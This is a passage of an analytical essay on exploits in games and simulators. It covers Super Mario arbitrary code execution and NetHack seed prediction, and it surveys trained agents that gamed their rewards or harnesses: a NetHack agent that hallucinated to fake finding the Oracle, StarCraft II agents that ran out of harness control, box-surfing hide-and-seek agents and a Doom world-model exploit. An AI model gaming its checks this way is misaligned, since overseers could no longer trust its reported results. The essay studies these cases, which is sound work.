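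The best tool-assisted run under the same rules takes 4:54.265, which is 0.034 seconds faster, or almost exactly two frames at the game's 60.1 frames per second. Another tool-assisted run takes 4:54.032, but it requires pressing left and right at the same time. A normal controller can't do that, and the rules for human runners forbid it.

Players have come close to exhausting only one route through the game. Record runs use warp zones, which the designers hid in the game, and pass through just 8 of the 32 levels. Top players may replay these levels thousands of times to improve a personal best, which makes them very good at the route but shows them little that is new. The limit of 4:54.265 also applies only to the techniques players already know.

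People who make tool-assisted runs explore more widely, and some put in a lot of work. Bailey, a writer for GamesRadar+, describes one project that took 16 months and hundreds of hours. But its goal was an unusual final score, and people working toward that have little reason to look for code execution.

The exploits that players did find changed where Mario was but gave the player no control over the program. A wall clip lets Mario move through solid blocks, and a wrong warp makes a pipe lead to the wrong place. The most famous result of a wall clip is the Minus World. Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025) recounts how players in the 1980s got through a brick wall in World 1-2 and ended up in a level labeled "World -1". Nobody can finish that level in the cartridge version.

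Players had also run their own code in the cartridge version, but only by swapping cartridges while the console was on. TASVideos describes a well-known swap with Tennis. Tennis counts the player's footsteps in the same place in memory where Super Mario Bros. keeps the number of the starting world, so walking in Tennis changes the world where Super Mario Bros. starts. A later, much more elaborate swap used Super Mario Bros. 3 to write a program into memory. Speedrunning rules normally ban swapping, and it is weak evidence of what a player can do from inside one game.

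### An accidental crash in The Lost Levels

The search that finally succeeded began with Super Mario Bros. 2, a harder sequel that Nintendo released in Japan in 1986 and later in the West as The Lost Levels. The sequel shares much of its code with the original game.

On March 13, 2025, nearly 39 years after the sequel's release, a player known as LuigiSidekick posted a clip of the game crashing in World 8-4, the last level. LuigiSidekick was playing casually on a Nintendo Switch and had no connection to speedrunning. No speedrunner noticed the clip for two weeks. The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* calls it a miracle that anyone did, since games crash often and for many reasons.

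On March 28 a player called Simplistic6502 found the clip, reproduced the crash in an emulator and looked for the cause. *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) traces the crash to a mistake in how the game makes room for large objects. The game has six slots for enemies and similar things. Bowser takes up two slots, as does a long firebar (a rotating chain of fireballs). If only one slot is free, the game keeps looking for a second one past the end of the list and uses the first place in memory that contains a zero.

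The first time this happens, the game overwrites an unused number and nothing goes wrong. The second time, it can overwrite the number that identifies the type of enemy in a slot. Green Koopas, a kind of turtle, are vulnerable because their number is zero. The overwrite turns the Koopa into an enemy that doesn't exist, and when the game looks for the routine that controls it, the processor ends up near the memory where the console stores controller input. The player can then supply instructions with the controller, much as in Super Mario World. In the first run to use the fault, the button presses made the processor jump to an address formed by the positions of two fireballs, where the code for the ending was stored.

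On March 29 the speedrunner Kosmic posted a clip of a working warp to the ending, made with tools by threecreepio, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*. A complete tool-assisted run followed on April 1. About a month after players identified the fault, Niftski used it by hand in a full run and beat his own record by more than 12 seconds.

According to The Gold Split, the exploit saves 17 seconds in the last level. The saving can't be much larger because players only know how to trigger the fault in World 8-4, when the game is nearly over. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) report in *Submission #10211* that their tool-assisted run is 19.25 seconds faster than the best one without code execution. TASVideos explains that the exploit also works in All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros., a 1986 promotional game whose final level is almost a copy of the sequel's.

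### A year of dead ends in the original game

Players asked whether the original had the same fault. It did, but alexyweb and colleagues wrote on April 1, 2025 that no level had enemies arranged in a way that made it usable. The Gold Split wrote that the method was unlikely to spread to other Mario games, but did not rule it out.

threecreepio agreed, recalling later, "I was confident that it was of course not possible", but decided to check anyway. The cartridge version looked hopeless because it would crash too early. But Nintendo had also sold the game on disk in Japan, for an add-on called the Famicom Disk System, and the disk version has a different Minus World. There the game reads part of its own program code as a list of enemies. This is the reverse of running data as code, and it fills the level with Bowsers that no designer put there.

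From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of these enemies that the game would produce, and gave up several times. The level is underwater, so Mario can't stomp on enemies, and they don't turn around when they bump into each other. Late in the year threecreepio asked other experts for help, and on Christmas Day several of them set up a group chat. At first they mostly found more reasons why it couldn't work.

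The exploit required one more enemy in the right place, but the only candidate, a Goomba, walked the wrong way. The first breakthrough came from remembering an ordinary rule: after a player has finished the game once, Buzzy Beetles replace Goombas. Buzzy Beetles turn toward the player when they land, so a player standing on the right side of the screen could lead one to Bowser and fill the last enemy slot.

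This triggered the fault, but with no green Koopa to overwrite, the game overwrote the number that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing, and the processor jumped to addresses belonging to the console's graphics chip. The data it reads there depends on what the chip is doing at that instant. threecreepio doubted that any emulator imitated this accurately enough to test it.

OnehundredthCoin, an emulator developer who had recently been studying this behavior, heard Kosmic say on a livestream that code execution in Super Mario Bros. was extremely close but not possible, and asked for the details. The processor would run one instruction, which depended on the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid that the player could steer. OnehundredthCoin tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed something potentially useful.

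None of the changes was good enough until Simplistic6502 pointed out that playing as Luigi instead of Mario would move some of them by one byte. One of the moved changes altered the code that handles power-ups, such as mushrooms. This is possible in the disk version because the console copies the program from the disk into writable memory. After the change, a mushroom rising out of a block makes the processor jump to a memory address just before the one that stores the controller inputs. threecreepio had failed for a year, but gained full control within 15 minutes of testing this change.

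The group then needed to change only a few numbers for the game to register the last castle as finished. It could have done much more, since threecreepio also built tools that can load other programs, including entire games, through the controllers.

Kosmic announced the discovery in a video around the start of April 2026. According to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), the crash in The Lost Levels set off the search. Kotaku reports that Kosmic told Polygon the trick needs many pixel-perfect inputs, which makes it very hard for a person to perform in real time. The published run is tool-assisted. Kosmic has played it back successfully on a real console at least three times, but it doesn't always work. The processor and the graphics chip can line up in four ways when the console is switched on, and in one of them the processor reads the wrong value. Consoles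 with older graphics chips can't run it at all.

The fault is also useless for setting ordinary records. According to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*, the shortest known route takes 5 minutes and 15 seconds, about 20 seconds longer than finishing the game normally.

### From crash to usable exploit

Noticing a fault, understanding it and making it useful are separate achievements, and each can take hours or decades.

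| Step | The Lost Levels | Super Mario Bros. (disk version) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Crash posted after nearly 39 years; speedrunners saw it 15 days later | No crash needed, because the sequel had revealed the fault |
| Understanding | Within days | Known by April 1, 2025 |
| Running chosen code | By March 29, 2025, a day after speedrunners saw the clip | Early 2026, after most of a year |
| Saving time | 17 seconds in the last level | Not so far |

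In Ocarina of Time, most of the delay came between noticing an oddity and explaining it. In The Lost Levels, most of it came before any expert had seen the crash. In Super Mario Bros., most of it came after players understood the fault, because they couldn't reach it. The age of a fault is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to exploit. Experts who saw the clip from The Lost Levels exploited the fault within days, although nobody had done so in 39 years.

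Chance played a large part in that case, though perhaps more in who saw the crash than in the crash itself. The Gold Split says that causing such a crash is relatively easy. Other people have probably crashed the same level over the years, restarted the game and thought no more about it. LuigiSidekick didn't know what had happened either, and asked "How the hell did I do that?" after the discovery.

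The group working on Super Mario Bros. also had a lot of luck, as its members readily say. The beetle happened to start in a useful place, and the processor happened to jump to memory close to the controller inputs. But people who work through hundreds of possibilities can expect a few to turn out well. Recognizing the useful ones took skill, including the help of someone who knew the graphics chip unusually well.

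Forty years without a find were weaker evidence that code execution was impossible than they seemed, because most of the effort in that time went into other things. When threecreepio and a few others looked specifically for a way to use this fault, they found one in about a year. Some players may have looked for code execution earlier and never published their failures, but threecreepio's decision to "actually check" suggests that the general confidence that it was impossible did not rest on a thorough search. One reader responded to the discovery by listing "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE [arbitrary code execution] hiding in it" among the falsehoods speedrunners believe.

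The better-known cartridge version still has no known code execution without swapping cartridges. This fault probably can't provide it, because the cartridge version crashes where the disk version continues, and the cartridge's program can't be rewritten in the same way. Technical reasons like these are better evidence than the absence of a discovery. But in April 2025 alexyweb and colleagues also had a technical reason to think that nobody could use the fault in Super Mario Bros., and it held up for only about a year.

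## NetHack: one game exploited by people, trained agents and a language model

NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987 and still under development. It runs in a text terminal, where letters and punctuation marks stand for monsters, objects and walls. The player must descend about 50 levels, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A character who dies stays dead, and the next game generates a new dungeon. Anyone can read the source code. People, trained agents and a language model have all found exploits in NetHack, so it allows a comparison that the console games do not.

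Researchers like NetHack because it is hard and takes little computing power to run. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) cites its hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and winning games that last hundreds of thousands of steps. The dungeon changes every game, so an agent can't memorize a route as it could in Super Mario Bros. Most agents play through the NetHack Learning Environment, a harness that researchers released in 2020. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses it to test language-model agents.

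People find the game hard too. Players won 146 of the 15,678 games in the 2023 edition of Junethack, a yearly tournament, or less than 1 percent, according to its *Some boring post tournament statistics*.

### Predicting the random numbers

NetHack uses random numbers to decide fights, treasure and much else. A formula generates these numbers in a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed, so two games with the same seed and the same actions turn out the same. A player who knows the seed can therefore try an action on a private copy of the game and see the result before deciding whether to do it in the real one.

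This is useful on public servers, where players value wins because nobody can change the program. It would be pointless on a player's own computer, where editing the game is easier. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) describes how players worked out the seeds of server games. One of them announced that a pile of gold held 70 pieces before the person playing had looked at it. The main public server switched to seeds that nobody could guess, but a player called Adeon then showed that players could still recover the seed by watching random events during play. Within a day or so of the published account, the server began to replace the seed at regular intervals.

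In 2019, a small team did it again on the same server. Their character, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 7 minutes and 15 seconds. According to pellsson's *SWAGGINZZZ*, a person spent the first six minutes getting the character to a suitable place, and a program played the rest of the game in about one minute. The program was a modified copy of NetHack that tried each stage repeatedly on the team's side and kept only the attempts that worked.

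Tool-assisted speedrunners do the same with saved states, but this team did it on a live server that offered none. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2,087 turns, close to the 2,071 of a conventional tool-assisted run at TASVideos. The best unassisted win at the time took 2,130. The team put in a lot of work, using rented computers to prepare and abandoning several earlier characters when their copy of the game drifted out of step with the server's.

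Replacing the seed regularly should have prevented all this. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* describes that fix under version 3.4.3, but the SWAGGINZZZ run used 3.6.1, so apparently nobody had carried the fix over.

The character did nothing that the game's rules forbid, and each lucky result could have happened to any player. But the team broke the intended rule that players don't know the outcome in advance. NetHackWiki lists this under "Definitely cheating", though it says that a server without the right patch may allow it. The fault is in the engine that underlies the rules about monsters and treasure, so it helped with almost everything the character did.

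The team had also wanted the record for the highest score. They could have set it, pellsson writes, but that would have meant sending the server a huge number of extra commands, which seemed a waste of a shared resource. An agent trained to maximize its score would have had no reason to avoid that waste.

Other players look for bugs to show them off. Junethack, the tournament with the 15,678 games, has run every June since 2011, according to Hardfought's *Tournaments*. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker describes a bug hunter known as Demo, who has won NetHack and its variants about 300 times. Nearly every year, Demo would enter a "hacked run" that used bugs found since the previous tournament to break the game in some way. This is one person's recollection, and Thacker does not say what the bugs were. If it is right, a single expert could find a usable bug in most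 years, even though the game's developers had been fixing bugs for decades.

### High scores on the first level

The 2021 NetHack Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, drew 631 submissions. Teams trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, wrote bots by hand, or combined the two. The organizers ranked entries by games won and then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. The best entry had a median of 5,300 points, just above what players consider a beginner's score. Human games that end in victory average almost 7 million.

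Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters there instead of going deeper. According to Hambro and colleagues, some of the camping was the teams' idea rather than something the agents learned. The organizers made every entry play all kinds of characters, including weak ones such as the Tourist, and a median score rewards keeping the weak ones alive. Several teams seem to have confined their agents to the top of the dungeon for this reason. Some also ended games early once they had enough points. The organizers suspect that staying near the surface is partly why so many characters fainted from hunger, since food runs out there.

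All of this is reward misspecification, as with the CoastRunners boat, rather than a breach of the game. In a smaller example of the same fault, another group's agent, trained only on the score, killed its own pet in 99.4 percent of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills from the agent. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* now reports a separate measure of progress alongside the score.

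The entries also had little opportunity to tamper with the harness or alter their results, because the organizers ran the game and the scoring code in a separate container from the agents. The organizers had reason to be careful about exploits in general, since earlier NetHack bots had often advanced by exploiting bugs that the developers later removed.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained agent that did find a way around its task. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent gets a reward only when it stands next to the Oracle. An agent that starts by acting at random will almost never get there, so it has nothing to learn from.

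To solve this, the researchers used a language model as a source of some common sense. NetHack often displays short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. They used its answers to train a second reward and added it to the one for finding the Oracle. The language model never played the game. The agent that played saw the screen, the messages and its character's statistics, and had no access to the source code.

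Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, while Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40 percent. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations, so either figure was remarkable. But when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and to kill and eat it. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. The agent then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the character survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle, and the harness would declare the task complete.

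The harness did so because it checked only whether a nearby character *appeared* to be the Oracle. In ordinary play, only the Oracle does. But hallucination changes how monsters look to the player without changing the monsters themselves, so another monster can look like the Oracle. When the researchers also required that the player not be hallucinating, the trick stopped working. Agents trained under the new condition still found the real Oracle in some games, though less often.

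Whether this counts as a breach is debatable. It was a breach of the harness, because the agent completed a task that its writers meant to be impossible without reaching the Oracle. The breach was mild, because the agent passed the check without tampering with it. The game itself, including the mold, worked as its designers intended, so someone who looks only at the game would class the case with the CoastRunners boat.

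Agents trained on the Oracle reward alone never found the trick, and neither did agents with other standard incentives to explore. To find it, an agent has to keep its character alive for thousands of turns until the right monster, one of hundreds of kinds, comes along. The character must then win the fight, eat the corpse, and leave the next monster alone, although attacking is usually the better choice. The reward comes only after all these steps, and a weak agent dies long before then, so it never discovers the fault.

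The second reward got the agent past these obstacles by making it better at the game. Agents trained on that reward alone fought more, gained more experience and lived longer. Two of the messages it rewarded most offer the player a corpse to eat, which probably helped. The researchers had also changed the environment so that agents could eat the food they carried, which makes the comparison with agents from earlier studies slightly less reliable.

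Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such faults, since a stronger search may find what weaker ones missed. The task's history supports this conclusion, because the harness came out in 2020 and nobody noticed the faulty check until an agent was good enough to reach it.

Greater ability made the exploit possible, but a small difference in training determined whether the agent used it. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2, keeping the meaning almost the same, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even though it had the same design and the same faulty check as the other agent. A single run or agent that doesn't exploit a check is therefore poor evidence that the check is sound.

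### A crash found in a few hours

The developers released NetHack 5.0.0 on May 2, 2026. In August, Thacker reported using GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, to look for bugs in it. The model could read the source code, and within a few hours it found a crash that a player could exploit.

Thacker enjoys hunting for bugs but says Demo is much better at finding deep ones in source code. With the model's help, Thacker reached first place on the main server's leaderboard for the new version, with 29.9 million points. Other players noticed something was wrong, and the server's developers patched the bug during the run, then later fixed a gap in the patch. The developers let the score stand, as they do with other hacked runs.

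A few hours is very little time to search a program that people have been examining since 1987, but some of the code was new. The release contained more than 3,100 fixes and changes, according to LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026), and the NetHack DevTeam (2026) warned players to expect some bugs. Demo, a human expert, had suspected a problem in the same part of the program a year earlier, so the model's advantage may have been mostly its speed and how little its user needed to know. Thacker does not say how often such searches fail.

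### Screen, score and source code

The searchers differed in what they could see and in what they were after, and both affected which layer they reached.

| Searcher | What it could see | Aim | Layer reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAGGINZZZ team | The server's screen, the source code and the workings of their own copy | Speed records | Engine (random numbers) |
| 2021 Challenge entries | The screen and data about the game's state | A high median score | None, since the play was lawful |
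| Oracle agent | The screen, messages and character statistics | The Oracle reward, plus messages that Llama 2 preferred | Harness (success check) |
| OpenAI model | The source code | A usable fault | The program beneath the game's rules |

Nobody in the table took control of the host computer, perhaps partly because nobody tried. OSV's *CVE-2020-5212* (2020) describes a memory fault in older versions of NetHack that could have let an attacker run code on some shared servers.

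Someone reading the source code can look for a fault without running into it first, even in parts of the program that ordinary play almost never touches. A trained agent learns about a rule only when the rule affects it during play. Kakao Brain, the team behind the best purely neural approach in the 2021 Challenge, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, and Hambro and colleagues mention no bug that any of them exploited. The public code also let the SWAGGINZZZ team turn the game into a tool for rehearsing their moves. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might encourage entrants to study the code.

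The goal also mattered. An agent trained on score gains nothing from a crash, which ends the game and stops it earning points, so it would learn to avoid the crashes that Thacker's model was looking for. The lack of reports of memory faults from trained agents is therefore very little evidence that NetHack has none.

We can't tell from these cases how much of the difference is due to source code, because the OpenAI model was also years newer than the trained agents, had far more knowledge of software, and had explicit instructions to find a fault. Separating these effects would require giving the same model the same task with and without the code. The Oracle agent shows that a fault can be found without the code. The screen was enough in that case because the faulty check depended on what the screen showed.

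## Hide-and-seek, StarCraft II and Doom: trained agents that exploited their simulators

Reinforcement learning starts with an agent that acts more or less at random. The training algorithm then makes actions that earned more reward more likely, and repeats this over many attempts, often millions.

Three experiments from 2018 and 2019 are well-known examples of trained agents exploiting their simulators. Dharna and colleagues recount them, partly in the researchers' own words.

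### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 on each step when they were all out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for using the objects. The agents played against copies of themselves, so whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder task.

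In early versions the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. With their head start, they always won. Packt Hub, repeating OpenAI's captions, says this happened only rarely. The physics worked as intended, but the designers had assumed that hiders would stay near the other objects, and the program didn't require it. The designers added outer walls and a penalty of 10 for any agent that strayed outside an 18-meter square.

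Baker and colleagues then watched a series of strategies appear. The last figure in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| What the agents learned | Games played by then (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
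| Seekers ride boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | 458 million |

Some 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the fort. The researchers had expected no new strategies at that point, since the seekers seemed to have nothing left to climb a fort with.

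The simulated agents moved by applying a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground, and grabbing an object bound them to it. This simplification is harmless while agents stay on the floor, but it let an agent on top of a box grab the box and move them both. A real person can't drag a box while standing on it, because any pull on the box comes with an equal and opposite push from the feet.

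Hiders also learned to push ramps into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Physics engines typically push solid objects apart once they overlap, but a hard push in a tight spot can overcome this. A similar flaw lets Link through the Door of Time. Packt Hub adds that seekers also exploited contact physics, launching themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. These tricks are not among the main stages, and OpenAI gave no game counts for them.

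The penalty for leaving the arena applied only to agents, so hiders could push a ramp out without being penalized. In a simpler version of the game, the designers also penalized agents for taking objects outside. This discourages the trick but doesn't make it impossible, and another variant suggests that the difference matters. In that variant, hiders tried to keep seekers from collecting food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a big fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still frozen and boxed them in.

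The researchers had penalized hiders for going near the outer walls, to keep them close to the food. With no penalty, the hiders learned the trick after about 35 billion steps of experience. They needed 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In that last case, they learned to stay in the middle and push the seekers away with a long box. The penalty, though not aimed at this trick, delayed its discovery without preventing it.

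Box surfing counts as a breach of the engine because the designers did not mean agents to move boxes around while standing on them, though they were happy to keep it. The team's own accounts of it vary. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was surprised and excited by it. The paper presents it as one of the agents' strategies, but also lists it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The hiders countered it by locking the boxes.

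The exploit also appeared only under favorable training conditions. Baker and colleagues compared seven versions of the game that varied in how much changed from one match to the next. Agents reached box surfing in the three versions with randomly placed walls, but in none of the four without walls. According to OpenAI, runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the earlier stage of locking the ramps. Agents could move in the same way in all these runs, so their failure to use the exploit was poor evidence that there was none, as with NetHack's faulty Oracle check.

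### StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in the war game StarCraft II. Each soldier or vehicle in one army has its own agent, which sees only its surroundings and decides where to move and whom to attack. The game's built-in AI is supposed to control the enemy army. The agents win if they destroy that army before time runs out.

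The default reward gives agents points for damage, kills and victory. Some enemies have shields that recover over time, so agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. This is reward misspecification rather than a simulator exploit, because the game's rules allow shooting at shields. An alternative reward avoids the problem by scoring only the outcome, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

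But the agents also found a way around that one. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without the extra rewards for damage and kills. Rewards were going up, and the team thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents and saw them running out of the harness's area of control, leaving the battle to StarCraft II's own AI.

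The fault was in the software connecting the agents to StarCraft II rather than in the game itself. The game is supposed to be able to command units by itself, and the battles that followed were real victories under its rules. But the connecting software let the agents give up control and still credited them with the result, because the reward was based on which side won, with no check on who was commanding the units.

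This exploit took almost no skill, unlike the NetHack agent's hallucination trick. A weak agent can find it early in training, because running out of an area is far easier to learn than coordinating an army.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that idle units in StarCraft II automatically fight back when attacked, and that the benchmark limits the influence of the game's built-in AI so that agents have to find their own tactics. Agents also cannot attack enemies that are out of range, which makes it harder to use the game's ready-made command for advancing and attacking.

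It is less clear how good the AI that took over was. Foerster calls it "pretty competent", but *SMAClite* (2023) reports that in a test of three of the published battles, removing the AI opponent did not change how the enemy behaved. The enemy units followed a single order, written into the map, to advance and attack. The agents' units may also have won with little more than their automatic reactions. If so, the early battles were easier than they looked, though the agents still won them without fighting.

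### Doom inside a neural network

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in an environment whose rules, unlike those of hide-and-seek and StarCraft II, nobody had written. They started from a scenario in the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

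The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained neural networks on these recordings to predict, from the current situation and the player's action, what would happen next and whether the player would die. Using each prediction as the starting point for the next produces a playable imitation of the game, called a world model. The researchers then trained a very small agent inside this world model, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly creates variations of the best performers.

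In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving, though neither effect is possible in the real game.

In an ordinary game, a programmer writes a rule that a fireball keeps going until it hits something, and the rule applies wherever the player goes. A neural network fitted to recordings of a game has such a rule only if its training happened to produce one, but it still makes a prediction for every situation, including those unlike anything in the recordings. Random play rarely includes long, purposeful sequences of moves, so the recordings contained little data on what happens when a player makes them. The network's predictions in such situations are guesses that its training never corrected.

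Some of these guesses will be too favorable to the player. Training an agent to survive steers it toward those guesses, because they yield the highest reward. *Deep SPI* (2025) makes the general point that a world model's accuracy is guaranteed only on average over its training data. The model may therefore be inaccurate in situations that are rare in that data, even if the new agent encounters them often.

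The agent also had the advantage of receiving the network's internal state as part of its input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see all of the game engine's memory. Tool-assisted speedrunners have this access while they prepare a run, but the agent had it throughout.

To make the world model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber made it less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game, where a player moving at random gets an average score of 210.

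| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent trained at the lowest temperature scored nearly perfectly in the world model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At that temperature, the monsters in the world model never fire, whatever the agent does, so the high score isn't evidence of a clever exploit. At higher temperatures they do fire, and the randomness makes the world model's remaining gaps harder to exploit. Too much randomness makes the world model so difficult that the agent learns less, which is why the best real-game score came at a temperature of 1.15.

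World models have since become much more capable. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains an agent to play Minecraft inside a video world model. But limited data still cause the same problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt a learned simulator for a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recordings, none of which contained a fall. At most 0.2 percent of the simulated episodes ended in a fall, but when the researchers tested the same controllers outside the learned simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

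The researchers also tried combining five predictors, but all five were trained on the same recordings, so the combination still lacked the missing information about falling. One controller trained with the combined predictors stood still, and another fell every time.

One remedy is to retrain the world model on new data collected wherever the changed agent goes. Another, according to a survey also called *World Models* (2026), is to keep simulated runs short so that errors have less time to build up.

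*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that there are limits to how far any such remedy can go. Call a way of choosing actions a policy, and let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns. The paper defines a world model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π) < J_real(π′).

The model ranks the worse policy higher. If the agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies, every world model that ranks policies differently from the real environment makes this mistake for some pair of policies, except a trivial model that scores them all the same. The theorem therefore rules out a nontrivial model whose only mistake is to treat some unequal policies as ties.

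This result is less serious than it sounds, because a single pair in the wrong order is enough to meet the definition, however small the difference, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will find the pair or gain much from it. The paper also introduces a looser definition and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without exploitation in that sense. This gives some theoretical support for keeping simulated runs short.

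### The evolved radio

All these exploits stayed inside software, whereas the circuit that earned a near-perfect score by picking up signals from nearby computers used its physical surroundings. It could do so because the evolutionary search tested every candidate on a physical board.

Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* that 10 of their 20 runs produced genuine oscillators at the target frequency. Layzell had first tried rewarding only real oscillation, but random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. They therefore rewarded noise as well.

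Even genuine oscillators could depend on other equipment in the laboratory. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and failed without it.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers decide in advance what can affect what, and would have had no reason to include emissions from an office computer. They also simulated the working oscillators, including the stray electrical effects they expected, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. An agent can exploit only what its actions or inputs connect it to, but with physical equipment it is very hard to list all the connections. The search that produced these circuits had no knowledge of electronics and only ten transistors to work with.

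### Surprises are not a sample

We know about these cases because somebody noticed something odd and reported it. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising, and they invite readers to send in more. Nobody has counted the training runs in which agents kept to the intended rules, and researchers have little reason to write about them. The anecdotes therefore show that trained agents can exploit physics engines, harnesses and learned simulators, but not how often they do. Dharna and colleagues may well be right that unexpected behavior is "commonplace" in modern AI, but a collection of this kind can't establish it.

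The collection may also leave out many exploits. The StarCraft II agents seemed to be making ordinary progress until someone watched them play. If nobody had, their scores would have been recorded as a success. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than these stories suggest. To measure it, researchers would have to choose the environments and the number of attempts in advance, then check every attempt, including those with unremarkable scores.

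## NHL 26 and SpeedrunBench: how well agents search for exploits and shortcuts

Two studies from 2026 come closer to that kind of measurement. In both, researchers wanted agents to find exploits or shortcuts, decided how the agents would search, and reported the attempts that found little. One study uses NHL 26, a hockey game whose publisher looks for exploits during development. In the other, SpeedrunBench, language models try to finish games as quickly as possible.

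### Ways past a hockey goalie

Electronic Arts (EA) publishes the ice hockey game NHL 26. During development, human testers look for moves that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably, and they repeat the search whenever a developer changes the goalie. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do part of this work.

In each attempt, the agent controls one skater against the goalie, with nobody else on the ice. The skater starts near the center line. The agent receives the positions and movements of the puck, the net and the goalie. It earns rewards for scoring goals, bringing the puck closer to the net, and taking shots that the game rates as promising. All training ran on a single PC.

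The researchers gave the agent only controls that a person has: two sticks for skating and handling the puck, and five buttons for feints. It could act only on every fifth frame, and the software smoothed its stick movements so that it couldn't rely on inhuman speed. These limits make sense for testing, since an exploit that no customer can perform does little harm. But they also rule out anything like the frame-perfect tricks in tool-assisted speedruns.

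The researchers first trained 20 agents separately by ordinary reinforcement learning, changing only the random starting conditions. Each took between 16 and 152 minutes to train. Nine learned to score with a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven with a backhand from the right. The algorithm was working properly, since it is designed to find whatever earns the most reward, but 18 of the 20 runs added nothing new to a list of the goalie's weaknesses.

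The solution was to stop rewarding strategies that earlier agents had already found. After training each agent, the researchers let it score 100 goals and recorded its most common type of shot and the average place it shot from. The next agent started afresh, with no reward for repeating that strategy. If r(z) is the ordinary reward for strategy z, the reward in a later round is

r_new(z) = 0 if an earlier strategy used the same type of shot from within 2 meters, and r(z) otherwise.

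The researchers ran two searches of this kind. In ten rounds, each search found both of the original shots and eight other strategies. One search stopped there, after 14 hours. The other continued to 30 rounds, which took 48 hours, but only 3 of its last 11 rounds produced a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time.

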